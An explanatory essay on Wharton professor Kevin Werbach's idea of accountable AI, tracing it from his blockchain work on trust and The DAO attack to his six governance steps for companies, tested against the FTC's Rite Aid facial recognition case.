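# Kevin Werbach on accountable AI and governance for businesses

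## Who is Kevin Werbach, and what does he mean by accountable AI?

Kevin Werbach is a professor at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, where he teaches law and business ethics. For three decades he has studied how companies and governments should handle new technologies, and since 2016 he has taught a course on the legal and ethical problems of data and artificial intelligence (AI). According to Wharton's faculty page, *Kevin Werbach*, as of fall 2026 he chairs his department, runs the MBA programme for executives as vice dean, and directs both the Wharton Accountable AI Lab and a project on blockchain and digital assets. He thinks the central question about AI in an organisation is who answers for it, and how. He uses the term "accountable AI" for the practices that connect AI's risks to concrete steps to prevent, reduce or redress harm.

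### From internet policy to AI

Werbach started in government, working on internet policy in the 1990s at the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that regulates communications. According to a July 2026 profile by Wharton, he belonged to a small group there that asked how the government should regulate the internet and how people would get access to it. In an early 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, he recalled that fewer than 50 million people were online at the time, and that most of them dialled in to America Online by telephone. He joined Wharton in 2004. His later subjects were broadband, gamification (the use of techniques from video games to motivate people in other settings) and blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that no single party controls it. The blockchain work led to a 2018 book about trust. He began teaching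 his AI course before that book came out.

As Werbach sees it, he has tried throughout his career to take up a technology's legal and policy questions while its effects are still uncertain, before it is too late to influence them. He uses social media as a cautionary example. In *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?*, an early 2025 interview with The Philadelphia Citizen, he acknowledged that nobody in 2005 could reasonably have foreseen what Facebook would become. But he said the signs were there later, and "we didn't move fast enough."

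AI only partly fits the pattern. Machine learning is decades old, and by the mid-2010s many companies were using it to run their operations, mostly out of public view. The chatbots that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 were new, and so was the political attention. In early 2025, Werbach thought AI was very far along in some respects and just beginning in others.

Werbach entered the field early, and little evidence exists yet about what works. He seems to accept this. When Knowledge at Wharton asked whether his lab would give companies best practices, he said it would first have to find out what organisations were doing, what succeeded and where the gaps were. He also said that most of the companies he speaks to do not know what the others are doing.

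### The course, the newsletter and the lab

Werbach's course *Big Data, Big Responsibilities* shows how long accountability took to become central to his thinking. The fall 2020 syllabus described fourteen sessions on "the law and ethics of business analytics", with classes on accuracy, transparency, fairness, privacy and manipulation. "Algorithmic accountability" was the topic of the last class. An earlier session covered who, if anyone, should bear responsibility for the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber self-driving car struck. It also introduced the "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails. For 40% of the grade, students audited a real organisation's use of data and recommended at least one technical mechanism, one legal requirement and one operational change.

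By fall 2026 the course was called "Accountable AI", and Wharton describes it as focusing on how AI systems fail, who is accountable when they do, and what evidence makes that accountability possible. eWeek reported that an earlier version, subtitled "Toward Accountable AI", was required in Wharton's AI for Business programme.

Werbach's public work on accountable AI dates mostly from 2024. That February, he set out six concerns for any organisation that develops or deploys AI in his newsletter, *The Road to Accountable AI*, and on April 18 he started a podcast of the same name. A week later, Wharton Executive Education (2024) announced Strategies for Accountable AI, a live online programme for managers that would begin on October 16 with Werbach as academic director. The programme was still running in fall 2026, at $8,000 a place, according to Wharton Executive Education's *AI and Analytics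 Programs for Executives*.

The Wharton Accountable AI Lab followed in January 2025. In the launch announcement from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the lab's parent body, Werbach said it would give organisations the tools and insights to implement AI "in trustworthy and compliant ways". The Wharton Accountable AI Lab works in three areas:

- AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, tests and records by which an organisation manages the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Audits, standards and codes of conduct belong here.
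- AI regulation, which takes in legislation, administrative rules and court decisions around the world.
- AI ethics, including how to allocate responsibility, whether AI systems could count as persons, and what AI does to meaningful work.

The lab held its first research conference on February 6, 2026. Werbach organised it with Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar who now co-leads the lab, and they chose 24 researchers from more than 160 submissions, according to the Initiative's account, *The Wharton Accountable AI Research Conference Asks Who Should Govern AI*.

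Much of this work depends on the distinction between developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which put them to use, often after buying them from another company. A bank that licenses a chatbot did not choose the training data and may be unable to inspect the model, but it decides which customers can use the chatbot and what the chatbot may tell them. In *Why Accountable AI*, a newsletter post, Werbach notes that developers and deployers will weigh the reasons for taking precautions differently, and that a single firm may also weigh them differently for different systems.

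### Obligation, evaluation, consequence

Werbach's definition came out of his teaching. On the first day of his required MBA course on responsibility in business, he asks students what "responsibility" means. They put their suggestions into a word cloud and argue about them. In his newsletter essay *What is Accountable AI?*, he writes that the class arrives at the word "accountability", which he defines as "the feeling (and the reality)" of three things.

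Werbach wants people to have obligations to others and to feel that those obligations are their own. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI tools come with risks. This Wharton professor is teaching 'accountable AI.'* (2024), he described the aim as mechanisms that make people "feel that they are the ones who have the obligation" to act.

It must be possible to evaluate whether you have met those obligations, so a promise that nobody could check would not qualify. Werbach connects the word "accountable" to accounting, which brings in measurement and standards.

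Failure may have consequences, which Werbach defines broadly. They include legal sanctions, a firm's rules, a supervisor's guidance and, at the mild end, the "little voice in your head". He told The Philadelphia Citizen that consequences are "not necessarily just punishment".

A hiring example Werbach gave The Philadelphia Inquirer helps show how the parts depend on each other. An AI system recommends one applicant over another, and the rejected applicant challenges the decision. The employer has an obligation to give applicants a fair process. But if its only explanation is that it followed the AI's recommendation, nobody can judge whether the process was fair, and any consequence will be arbitrary. The failure is in the evaluation, and the employer could have prevented it only beforehand, by choosing a system it could explain or by keeping better records.

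The same structure underlies Werbach's claim that responsibility without accountability goes wrong in one of two ways. It may become a set of principles, "which have no weight behind them". For example, a company might publish a commitment to fairness, but nobody tests for it and nothing happens when a system turns out to be unfair. Or it may become compliance, which he calls too rigid for the challenges of reality. He mostly asserts this second point without arguing for it, but one reason could be that a rulebook fixes a firm's obligations when it is written. Werbach's example of a new risk is an employee at a financial firm who types confidential information into a chatbot as if it were a search engine, unaware that the provider may store the query and train on it. A rulebook written before chatbots might have no rule against this, even though the employee already had a duty to protect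 the information.

### The case for the word

The field already had many names. "Responsible AI" is the common industry label for company programmes that deal with AI's ethical and legal problems. The European Union adopted "trustworthy AI" when it began its regulatory work in 2018. Werbach uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He grants that each term has value and that no single term will ever become the standard.

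Werbach thinks the word "ethical" settles little because nobody is against it, and that it leads organisations to state principles when they should be deciding on steps. "Responsible" is closer to what he wants, but he thinks it still doesn't get firms to build structures that assign and check obligations. He says less about "trustworthy" and "safe". His essay treats trustworthiness as a goal that still needs a method, and as one of the values that accountability includes and turns into action. It associates safety with people who worry about future AI, as opposed to those who deal with existing problems. That explains why he did not want "safe" as the name for the whole field, but it is hardly an objection to the word.

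He also argues from timing. He writes in the essay that AI's problems are "fairly well mapped out" and that tools exist to address most of them, so the main question left for developers and deployers is how. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Knowledge at Wharton in early 2025, when he listed privacy, bias, intellectual property and manipulation and then said "we don't have good solutions." The 2025 statement seems closer to the truth, and it matters for the definition because evaluation needs a standard. Where nobody yet knows what an adequate test for bias looks like, a firm can be willing to answer for its system and still have no agreed standard to be judged by.

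Werbach's own institution doesn't always use the word "accountable" either. The lab's motto promotes the "responsible and trustworthy" use of AI. This hardly weakens his argument, since he never asked for the other terms to disappear, but it suggests that the label matters less than the three-part definition.

### What the definition leaves out

Werbach acknowledges that a company can call itself accountable "with no real commitment", just as it can call itself ethical or trustworthy, and many have. He argues that aiming for accountability at least forces attention to constraints, trade-offs and assessments. Whether it does depends on how strictly one defines accountability, and a stricter definition is available.

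Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, define accountability as answerability, which means that an agent must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, questions and judges it. They set three conditions: both must recognise the forum's authority, the agent must face interrogation, and the arrangement must limit the agent's power to carry out its task as it likes. They divide any accountability relation into seven features, which they illustrate with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Werbach's definition covers some of these features better than others.

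| Feature | The bank's case in Novelli and colleagues | Werbach's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Context: what for? | Granting a loan | Any setting |
| Range: about what? | The algorithm that rates creditworthiness | The obligations a person or firm has |
| Agent: who? | The bank | Whoever holds the obligation |
| Forum: to whom? | The customer | "Others", with no named evaluator |
| Standard: according to what? | Discriminatory data as the fault | Open to debate and change |
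| Process: how? | The customer requests an explanation | Evaluation of some kind |
| Implications: what follows? | Possibly a revised decision | Anything from conscience to legal sanction |

Werbach's account is weak on the forum, the party that judges the conduct. He requires that somebody could evaluate the conduct but does not specify who, and by counting the little voice of conscience, he allows the agent to be its own judge. Novelli and colleagues rule this out: "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." They assign private conscience to moral responsibility, which they separate from accountability. Either can exist without the other, as when the law holds a firm strictly liable for harm that was nobody's moral fault.

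The two accounts are closer than this suggests. For Novelli and colleagues, managers and supervisors can serve as a forum, so the internal oversight that Werbach cares about qualifies. His interest in feeling is also practical, because procedures that no employee sees as their own job tend not to get done. But the stricter version is plainly a better test of a company's claims. Under Werbach's wording, a firm could point to the good conscience of its engineers, whereas the stricter version requires it to name the people it answers to, show that they can question it, and say what happens if they are dissatisfied. Those requirements are what "accountable" adds to "ethical" or "responsible", if it adds anything.

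These conditions are harder to meet with AI than with most products. Novelli and colleagues describe a problem of "many hands", in which so many people and firms contribute to an opaque system that no one can trace a bad outcome to any one of them. The result may be a gap, where nobody answers, or a surplus, where procedures pile up inefficiently. A common example of the gap is a deployer blaming the developer while the developer blames how the deployer used the product. Werbach's 2026 course questions address this more directly than his earlier definition because they ask who answers, and on what evidence, which assumes that somebody is there to hear the answer.

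The accounts also differ on compliance. Werbach treats it as what responsibility becomes when accountability is missing, while Novelli and colleagues count it among accountability's four goals, along with reporting, oversight and enforcement. The difference is partly in how they use the word. He means following rules as an end in itself, while they mean keeping conduct in line with legal and ethical standards. But their version is a useful corrective for a manager who might read Werbach's remark as a reason to take the rules lightly.

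### Speeding up good adoption

The description of Werbach's November 2025 webinar, Wharton's *Accountable AI* (2025), presents the approach as a way of "accelerating effective AI implementation" through trust and responsibility, and expressly not as a way of slowing or stopping AI. But he told Knowledge at Wharton that while companies must invest quickly in some areas, they need to slow down and ask questions in others. Many of the firms he talks to worry less about regulators than about deploying a system that gives customers false information. Whether accountability speeds adoption is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

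The same interviewer sorted people into those who fear AI, those who celebrate it and those who proceed with caution, and asked Werbach where he belonged. "All three," he said. He reasoned that people who fear AI believe it is powerful and will be widely used, as its enthusiasts do, and that nobody can sensibly celebrate it without admitting the problems. The first point is a little oversimplified, because someone can fear AI's power and wish that nobody had built it, without celebrating anything. Still, his answer conveys his working assumption that adoption will go ahead and that the open question is how well it will go. He has since put more emphasis on his fears. In *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point*, an October 2026 Knowledge at Wharton podcast episode, he spoke about AI's growing risks and why government regulation may be necessary for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose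 systems of their time.

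## What did his work on blockchain and trust argue, and how does it bear on AI?

In his first years of teaching his AI course, Werbach did much of his research on blockchain. Enthusiasts hoped it would let strangers deal with each other without relying on banks, courts or anyone else. Werbach shared some of the excitement, and told Knowledge at Wharton that blockchain was "going to change the world." But in *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* (2018) he argued that it only changes what people have to trust, and that it works badly without governance and law. The publisher's description, which Wharton reproduces, summarizes the thesis as "law and the blockchain need each other."

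### Four architectures of trust

Werbach defines trust as a willingness to rely on someone without being certain of them. In a December 2018 interview with Bruce McConnell, he described it as doing business with another party "even though you are not absolutely 100 percent certain" that they will follow through. The same idea appears in the title of a 2019 guest newsletter, reposted as *We must build tech we trust... and trust is about confident vulnerability*. In his chapter *The Siren Song* (2020), he points out that nobody would say they trust that two and two make four, because nothing could go wrong. Trust is valuable because it lets people skip checking, which also makes it open to abuse.

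The book describes four trust architectures, which are institutional or technical arrangements that let people rely on others they cannot check for themselves. Dragan Boscovic's 2019 review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Who Can You Trust?*, outlines them.

Peer-to-peer trust rests on morals and reputation. You lend your car to a neighbour because you know her, and because the other neighbours would find out if she kept it.

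"Leviathan" trust, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state, relies on a government to enforce agreements. For example, a landlord can rent a flat to a stranger because a court will hold both of them to the lease.

Intermediary trust requires a third party that both sides rely on. In Boscovic's example, a buyer and a shop may know nothing about each other, but both trust the credit card system.

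The fourth architecture, distributed trust, is the new one in the book's title. Werbach also calls it "trustless trust", a phrase from the investor Reid Hoffman. Users trust the system as a whole without trusting any particular member of it. Someone sending bitcoin abroad, for example, needs no bank. Thousands of computers keep the ledger, and about every ten minutes some of them compete to validate the next batch of payments and earn a reward. More computing power improves a competitor's odds, so a thief trying to rewrite the record would have to compete against the rest of the network combined.

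In practice, people still need intermediaries. Andres Guadamuz, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, notes that very few users have the technical skill to be self-reliant, so most end up trusting a company to hold or exchange their currency. Those companies are a weak point. Werbach cites an estimate that thieves took $1.2 billion of cryptocurrency between the start of 2017 and May 2018, although nobody had managed to alter Bitcoin's ledger.

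Some scholars think "trust" is the wrong word for what blockchain users have. Oxford Law Blogs' *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020) argues that trust means choosing to rely on someone under uncertainty, whereas blockchain users submit to a system that follows predefined rules, which gives them confidence instead. Werbach defines trust in nearly the same way, so the disagreement is about how much uncertainty a blockchain leaves. Werbach says it leaves some, because the ledger's permanence is a matter of probability and because people can agree to change the ledger, as they did in 2016.

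### The attack on The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Smart contracts, which are agreements written as software that runs automatically, collected the money and counted the votes. Investors put in 11.5 million ether, which was worth about $150 million and made up nearly 15% of all the ether in circulation.

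According to Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, the fund's website told investors that the code was the controlling legal authority. Any explanation in ordinary language was "merely offered for educational purposes". (Nicolas Cornell is a legal scholar at the University of Michigan.)

In June 2016, before the fund had financed anything, an attacker found a flaw in a small part of its payment code. The attacker made the same request repeatedly, moving roughly a third of the money into a separate "child DAO". Estimates of the loss range from $50 million to more than $60 million, mainly because the price of ether was changing.

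Werbach and Cornell consider this clearly an attempted theft. But every step was formally valid under the fund's rules, and the software could not distinguish a malicious series of transactions from a legitimate one. If a court had ordered the money returned, nobody could have carried out the order.

The code also blocked withdrawals for thirty days, which gave the Ethereum Foundation, a body that supports the network, time to respond. It produced new software that changed the blockchain's records to give the investors their money back. This kind of change, called a "hard fork", splits a blockchain into two incompatible versions, and it works only if enough of the computers on the network adopt it. Most did, but a minority kept running the original version as Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the money.

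The dissenters made a serious argument that if the Foundation could persuade the network to undo $50 million of transactions once, it could do so again, perhaps in a less obvious case that favoured its own leaders. Many people behind The DAO also had ties to the Foundation. Werbach grants that a commitment is worth little if people can drop it whenever something goes wrong, and compares the danger to banks taking bigger risks because they expected a bailout.

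His view of the rescue seems to have softened. In 2017 he and Cornell wrote that it had undermined confidence in Ethereum. By 2020 he pointed out that the price of ether had recovered and then climbed, and that many people found the Foundation's response reassuring. The price is weak evidence, though, since 2017 was a bubble year for cryptocurrency in general.

### Why code still needs governance and law

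Werbach and Cornell argue that contract law exists mainly to deal with grievances afterwards, rather than to make people keep their promises. In their view, software that cannot break a promise doesn't do contract law's job better, because it does something else. They compare a smart contract to a pail of water that someone balances on top of a door. He hasn't promised to soak the next person who comes through, but he has made it inevitable.

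Parties to a smart contract can still have grievances, because one of them may have signed under duress, the terms may be illegal, or something may happen that neither side thought of. If Amazon's computers send you the wrong e-book, your agreement with Amazon settles the matter, and the software is only a tool for carrying it out. In a smart contract the software is the agreement, so there is nothing else to appeal to, and a court can at most try to get the money moved back.

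Werbach's other reason is that no important contract covers every possible outcome. Judges and juries fill the gaps by interpreting what the parties meant, and code makes the gaps more dangerous by removing that discretion. Karen Levy makes a related criticism in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017), arguing that smart contracts rest on "a thin conception of what law does".

Werbach still did not want the law to take over. In *Trust, But Verify*, a paper he first posted in 2016, he writes that the central question is "not how to regulate blockchains, but how blockchains regulate". He argues that code can supplement legal enforcement, complement it or sometimes replace it, and warns that rigid rules imposed too early would stifle useful experiments. Maxwell and Diffenthal (2016), two lawyers who summarised the draft, drew a more modest conclusion from it, that where the legal system is already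 strong, blockchain will probably leave the relationship between law and code much as it was. The DAO supports their view that courts and human judgment are needed, but it also shows that code can put money beyond a court's practical reach, at least for a while.

### From contracts to algorithmic governance

*The Siren Song* extends the argument from single contracts to whole systems that govern people by algorithm. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists call this a commitment device, which limits your future choices because you expect to choose badly. The drawback is that the crew would also have ignored Odysseus if he had warned them of rocks. A blockchain works in much the same way, since people can rely on a record that nobody can change.

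Werbach argues that such systems will always risk catastrophe unless their designers build in ways for people to intervene. He calls this "governance by design" and distinguishes four levels. Consensus rules handle daily operation. Override rules settle who may reverse a bad result, as after the DAO attack. The third level is a procedure for changing the rules themselves, and the fourth is a way to decide who takes part in governing.

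A 2017 accident shows why the override rules need to exist beforehand. A user deleted a smart contract that the wallet software of Parity, a blockchain company, depended on, and more than $280 million of ether became inaccessible. Nobody benefited from the loss, but because Parity had close ties to Ethereum's founders, a rescue would have looked like a bailout for insiders. The money was still inaccessible in summer 2018.

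The best objection to this comes from the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, who distinguishes enforcing rules from making them in *The blockchain paradox* (2016). He argues that a blockchain may enforce its rules impartially, but people still write and revise those rules, and they need an accountable way to do it. Once they have one, they are already trusting somebody, so they could just as well let a trusted party run an ordinary database.

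Werbach accepts much of this. He says Lehdonvirta effectively rebuts the most inflated claims for blockchain, and that the DAO rescue was a triumph of conventional governance. He answers that a commitment can be credible without being absolute, and that a decentralised community may be able to build institutions that make such commitments. The rescue partly supports him, because each computer's operator could choose which version to run, a choice that a bank's customers don't have. However, Lehdonvirta had already observed that people want to be on the network everyone else uses, so leaving is difficult. The objection weakens Werbach's case for blockchain more than his case for governance. He acknowledged in 2020 that few people used cryptocurrencies for payments and that many corporate trials had disappointed their backers.

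Werbach then turned to China's Social Credit System, which has a very powerful central authority and uses databases, blacklists and software to promote compliance with law and social values. In *Orwell that Ends Well?* (2022), he argues that the usual Western picture of it as a tool for crushing dissent is "decidedly incomplete". He considers it the most advanced prototype of regulation by algorithm, with three parts: shared data, feedback that uses the data to influence behaviour, and principles and legal limits meant to restrain abuse. He writes that it could be the West's future or a cautionary tale.

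The most troubling objection comes from an essay on the LPE Project site that isn't a reply to Werbach. Its author opposes all social credit systems because governing people by algorithm tends towards "a tyrannical granularity", which is more exacting and intrusive than older forms of social order. One example is a classroom system designed to scan pupils' faces every 30 seconds and log their emotions. If the constant measurement is the harm, legal limits on misuse don't remove it. Those limits are also hard to count as real restraint because the government behind the social credit system sets them. Werbach can still say that the system is worth studying, and his article treats its flaws as instructive, but there is much stronger evidence that it extends power than that it restrains it.

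### What carries over to AI

Werbach has drawn some of the links to AI himself. In 2024 he recalled his book on trust and wrote that AI could speed up the wider crisis of trust through misinformation and deepfakes. He added that the crisis also affects AI, since people who distrust it may not use it. The social credit article lists "ubiquitous artificial intelligence" among the challenges for which China's system has lessons, and The Living Library recorded an earlier version subtitled *Social Credit as Regulation for the Age of AI*.

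*The Siren Song* makes the most specific comparison, using AI as the model for blockchain. Werbach writes that people cannot easily trace a machine learning system's outputs back to its inputs, so hidden biases can enter. He describes a growing consensus that humans must stay in the loop and says blockchain systems "need something similar."

Other parallels can be inferred from his work, though he does not draw them in these writings. The DAO looks like a clear failure of accountability as he later defined it, in terms of obligation, evaluation and consequence. Its terms made the code the final authority, so no person owed investors an answer, and the only standard for judging the outcome was the code itself. An employer who defends a hiring decision by saying that the AI recommended it is similarly treating the system as the final authority.

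One can also infer that organisations should decide who may override an AI system before they need to do so. The Ethereum community struggled in 2016 partly because nobody knew who should take part in the decision. A hospital that discovers an error in its AI for ranking patients would face the same problem if it had never decided who may suspend the system and who may revise the rankings.

One can also infer from the four architectures that most AI products rely on the older kinds of trust, and that there is usually a company to hold responsible. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a loan is trusting the bank as an intermediary, backed by the courts, rather than a network with no one in charge.

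### Where the comparison fails

A smart contract runs fixed rules that people can read. Investigators could find the faulty part of The DAO's code, and a careful reader could in principle have found it earlier, although the code's readability did not keep investors from putting in $150 million. A learned model's behaviour comes from patterns it picked up in training rather than from a list of readable rules, and even its developer may be unable to predict how it will respond to a new case or explain its response. Accountability for an AI system therefore has to depend much less on reading the code and more on testing and monitoring.

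Blockchain and AI systems also fail in different ways. The DAO failed because its software applied the rules literally and could not consider what anyone had meant. According to Jotwell, Werbach wrote in his 2018 book that computers lacked the understanding needed to resolve ambiguity in contracts, despite advances in machine learning. That no longer describes what AI can do, since language models can now offer a sensible interpretation of an unclear clause. But they can also offer a wrong one that sounds just as sensible. Everyone could see that the money had moved after the DAO attack, while a person who oversees an AI system may never notice the mistake that calls for an override.

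AI is often easier to control than a blockchain. A company can normally switch off or replace a model it runs on its own computers, whereas nobody could simply switch off The DAO. AI comes closest to a blockchain's permanence when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But the harm AI causes can be harder to undo. Ethereum could restore the investors' money because it existed only as entries in the ledger. If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer can correct its records, but by then someone else may have the job.

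## What does he advise companies to do, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of Werbach's advice concerns what companies should do before and during their use of an AI system, because they often cannot undo the harm it causes. He gives five reasons to act and six steps to take. The steps are sensible, and at least one well-documented failure shows what can happen without them. But there is little evidence that companies that follow such steps cause less harm, and Werbach has acknowledged that companies lack data on what works.

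### Five reasons to act

Werbach's first reason for companies to practice accountable AI is that it is right. He thinks they should want to avoid manipulating people or treating them unfairly, and shouldn't wait for data before acting. His other reasons are risk, trust, business benefits and regulation, and he supports them with surveys mostly from 2022 and 2023.

Werbach cites the law firm Weil Gotshal, which found that 18% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 discussed AI as a risk factor in their 2023 annual filings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he thought the number "probably should have been higher". He also cites a 2022 survey by DataRobot, which sells AI software. More than a third of respondents said their firms had already experienced incidents involving AI bias, and 62% of that group said they had lost revenue as a result.

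He supports his case on trust with a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. His evidence for business benefits is a 2023 Algomarketing survey of marketing leaders, three quarters of whom said their firms had delayed projects over ethical concerns. He also cites KPMG's 2023 findings on regulation, in which 84% of respondents expected independent audits of AI models to become mandatory within four years, while 18% thought they had the in-house expertise to audit their own systems.

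DataRobot and KPMG sell help with AI, so they benefit when companies worry about it. A bigger problem is that none of these surveys compares companies that govern AI well with companies that don't. DataRobot's figures suggest that bias incidents are expensive, but not that governance would have prevented them. Algomarketing's figure could count against Werbach. He takes the delays as a sign that companies need accountability to get the full benefit of AI, but they may only show that ethical review takes time.

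Newer figures support his view that many companies are unprepared. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), produced with UNESCO, covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. Katie Fowler, who works for the foundation and has been a guest on Werbach's podcast, reported in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (2026) that 44% of these companies publish an AI strategy, but 76% of those show no evidence of a policy for checking training data quality. The foundation also reported that only 14% of boards regularly discuss AI, at a time when 88% of companies use it in at least one part of the business.

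Some companies may have unpublished policies, so the real gap is probably smaller. The figures also don't measure whether companies with policies do less damage.

Companies weigh these reasons differently, so Werbach suggests that each one work out which reason matters most and design its programme around it. A company that mainly worries about regulation, for example, should check its programme against current and upcoming rules. Planning for upcoming rules has become harder because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay several deadlines for high-risk AI systems, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative noted.

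### The six steps

In September 2025 Werbach condensed his advice into six steps for Wharton's guide *Operationalize AI Accountability*, part of a series that leaders can supposedly start using within 15 minutes. He specifies who should be involved only for the governance body and the accountable person or team. For the other steps, the table includes suggestions about who is best placed to do the work.

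| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Define uses and limits | The business unit that wants the system | A written purpose, and a list of things the system must not do |
| Set up a governance framework | Leaders from legal, risk, ethics and operations, alongside data science | Standards, and reviews of high-impact uses |
| Assign human accountability | A person or team with legal, ethical and operational authority | Someone who answers for the system, and a way to raise concerns |
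| Ensure explainability | Technical staff, with the employees who use the system | An explanation of the system and its decisions that a non-expert can follow |
| Test for bias and harm | Technical staff or outside auditors | Regular test results, including results for unusual cases |
| Document and communicate | The accountable person or team | Records of training, testing, deployment and updates, with a summary for employees and other stakeholders |

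The steps depend on each other. Testers need to know what the system is for before they can decide which errors matter, and their results are useless if nobody has the authority to act on them. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Werbach also said that chief legal officers should help their colleagues understand risks and go ahead with projects, rather than just block them, and should take the lead on data governance.

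His guide gives three examples of companies that do this kind of work. At JP Morgan, the head of AI policy reports to the chief executive, and more than 20 people work on responsible AI governance within the team that manages the risks of the bank's models. Salesforce set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018, where ethicists, policy experts and technologists assess risks across the company. Mastercard has an AI Governance Council and works with the Quebec research institute Mila to test for and reduce bias. Caroline Louveaux, who leads Mastercard's work on privacy and AI, said on Werbach's podcast in October 2025 that the company automates its assessments of low-risk systems.

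These examples show that large companies can pay for such programmes, but not that the programmes work, because Werbach reports offices, staff and principles but no results, such as how many systems a council rejected or how many errors the testers found. He does give a result for Walmart in the Pharmaceutical Executive interview, where he praises its Responsible AI Pledge and says its conversational AI raised customer satisfaction scores by about 38%. But customers might have been just as satisfied without the pledge.

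### What the steps would have changed at Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The software compared customers' faces on camera with a database of "persons of interest" and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a likely match. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took the company to court, and Rite Aid settled. In *What is Accountable AI?*, Werbach briefly cites the case to show that existing law applies to AI. He doesn't apply his six steps to it, but the FTC (2023) described the failures in enough detail for readers to apply them.

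The FTC's account consists of allegations. According to The Blaze, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC said the company used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020.

**Uses and limits.** Rite Aid had a clear purpose, to keep suspected criminals out of its stores, but few limits. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and added at least tens of thousands of people to the database. For most of them, the alert came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Written limits could have barred employees from removing anyone because of an alert alone. Werbach gives facial recognition in sensitive contexts as an example of a red line, and a pharmacy is arguably a sensitive context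 because people collect their medicines there.

**Governance.** An internal Rite Aid presentation that argued for expanding the facial recognition programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". A lawyer or risk officer on a governance board would probably have added false accusations, and might also have questioned where the company installed the system. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

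**Human accountability.** In May 2020, Rite Aid employees in the Bronx added a photo to the system's database. By July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles, but Rite Aid did not remove it. Someone responsible for the system's results could have done so within days. Rite Aid could not expect its first vendor to take that responsibility, because the contract disclaimed any liability for misidentification.

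**Explainability.** The software scored how confident it was that two images showed the same person, but the alerts generally left the score out, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid also told employees not to reveal the technology to customers, so a customer who had to leave might never learn why. Rite Aid could have fixed both problems without knowing how the software worked internally.

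**Testing.** Rite Aid didn't ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and didn't measure false matches during its pilot. It didn't ask for test results when it switched vendors either. Even a crude check would have revealed the problem, because the software once produced over 900 alerts for a single image in five days, across more than 130 stores. Because of false matches, employees searched an 11-year-old girl and called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo of "a white lady with blonde hair".

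Rite Aid required employees to record what happened after every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts, so the company couldn't calculate how often the system was wrong. Rite Aid also often ignored its own standards for image quality and rarely checked compliance with its training requirement.

Rite Aid already had parts of what Werbach recommends, at least on paper. Since 2010 it had also been under an FTC order that required a written data security programme and independent assessments every two years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid broke this order too, partly by assessing many of its suppliers' security orally and keeping no records. The order did not cover the accuracy of facial recognition, but it shows that a company may not use controls even when it is legally required to have them.

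The settlement also went further than Werbach's guide in some ways. Besides a five-year ban on facial recognition for security or surveillance, the FTC proposed requiring Rite Aid to tell people when it adds them to any future biometric database or acts against them because of it. The company would also have to investigate complaints, and shut a system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm. Werbach asks for "clear pathways for raising and addressing concerns", but he doesn't say whether customers should be able to use them or when a company should shut a system down. This is a significant gap, because redress is part of what he means by accountable AI.

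### Explaining a generative model

The explainability step is the hardest to carry out. Werbach tells companies to use models that they can explain to non-experts and to communicate why a model made a specific decision. "If a decision can't be explained, it can't be trusted," he writes. Taken literally, this would rule out large language models for most decisions about people, because even their developers cannot reliably trace why a model gave a particular answer. A company can ask the model for an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

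In early 2025, Werbach told Knowledge at Wharton that explaining generative AI was "a fascinating area of advanced research". A few months later, he made it a routine step for managers, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier description.

Companies can achieve a weaker version of the step, because they can sometimes explain a decision without explaining the model. Suppose an employer uses a language model to summarise job applications, and a recruiter then scores the applicants against written criteria. The employer can tell a rejected applicant which criteria they didn't meet and what the recruiter relied on. But this works only if the recruiter reads the applications, because otherwise the model's summaries may have determined the outcome.

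Testing can partly make up for the lack of an explanation. On Werbach's podcast in autumn 2025, Derek Leben, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended counterfactual tools, which check whether a particular feature affects a decision. For example, the employer could submit the same applications under men's and women's names. A consistent difference in the results would show that the names matter, even if nobody could explain how. Werbach's step would be more realistic if he asked for the reasons behind the company's decision and test evidence about the model, instead of an explanation of the model itself.

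### Do boards and audits do more than produce paperwork?

A governance board can prevent harm only if its members understand the systems they review and have the power to stop one. Several of Werbach's podcast guests doubt that boards usually meet these conditions. Richa Kaul, whose company Complyance sells governance software, said on the podcast in April 2026 that many corporate AI committees lack the technical knowledge to question vendors. They may not ask, for instance, where customer data goes or whether the vendor trains other clients' models on it.

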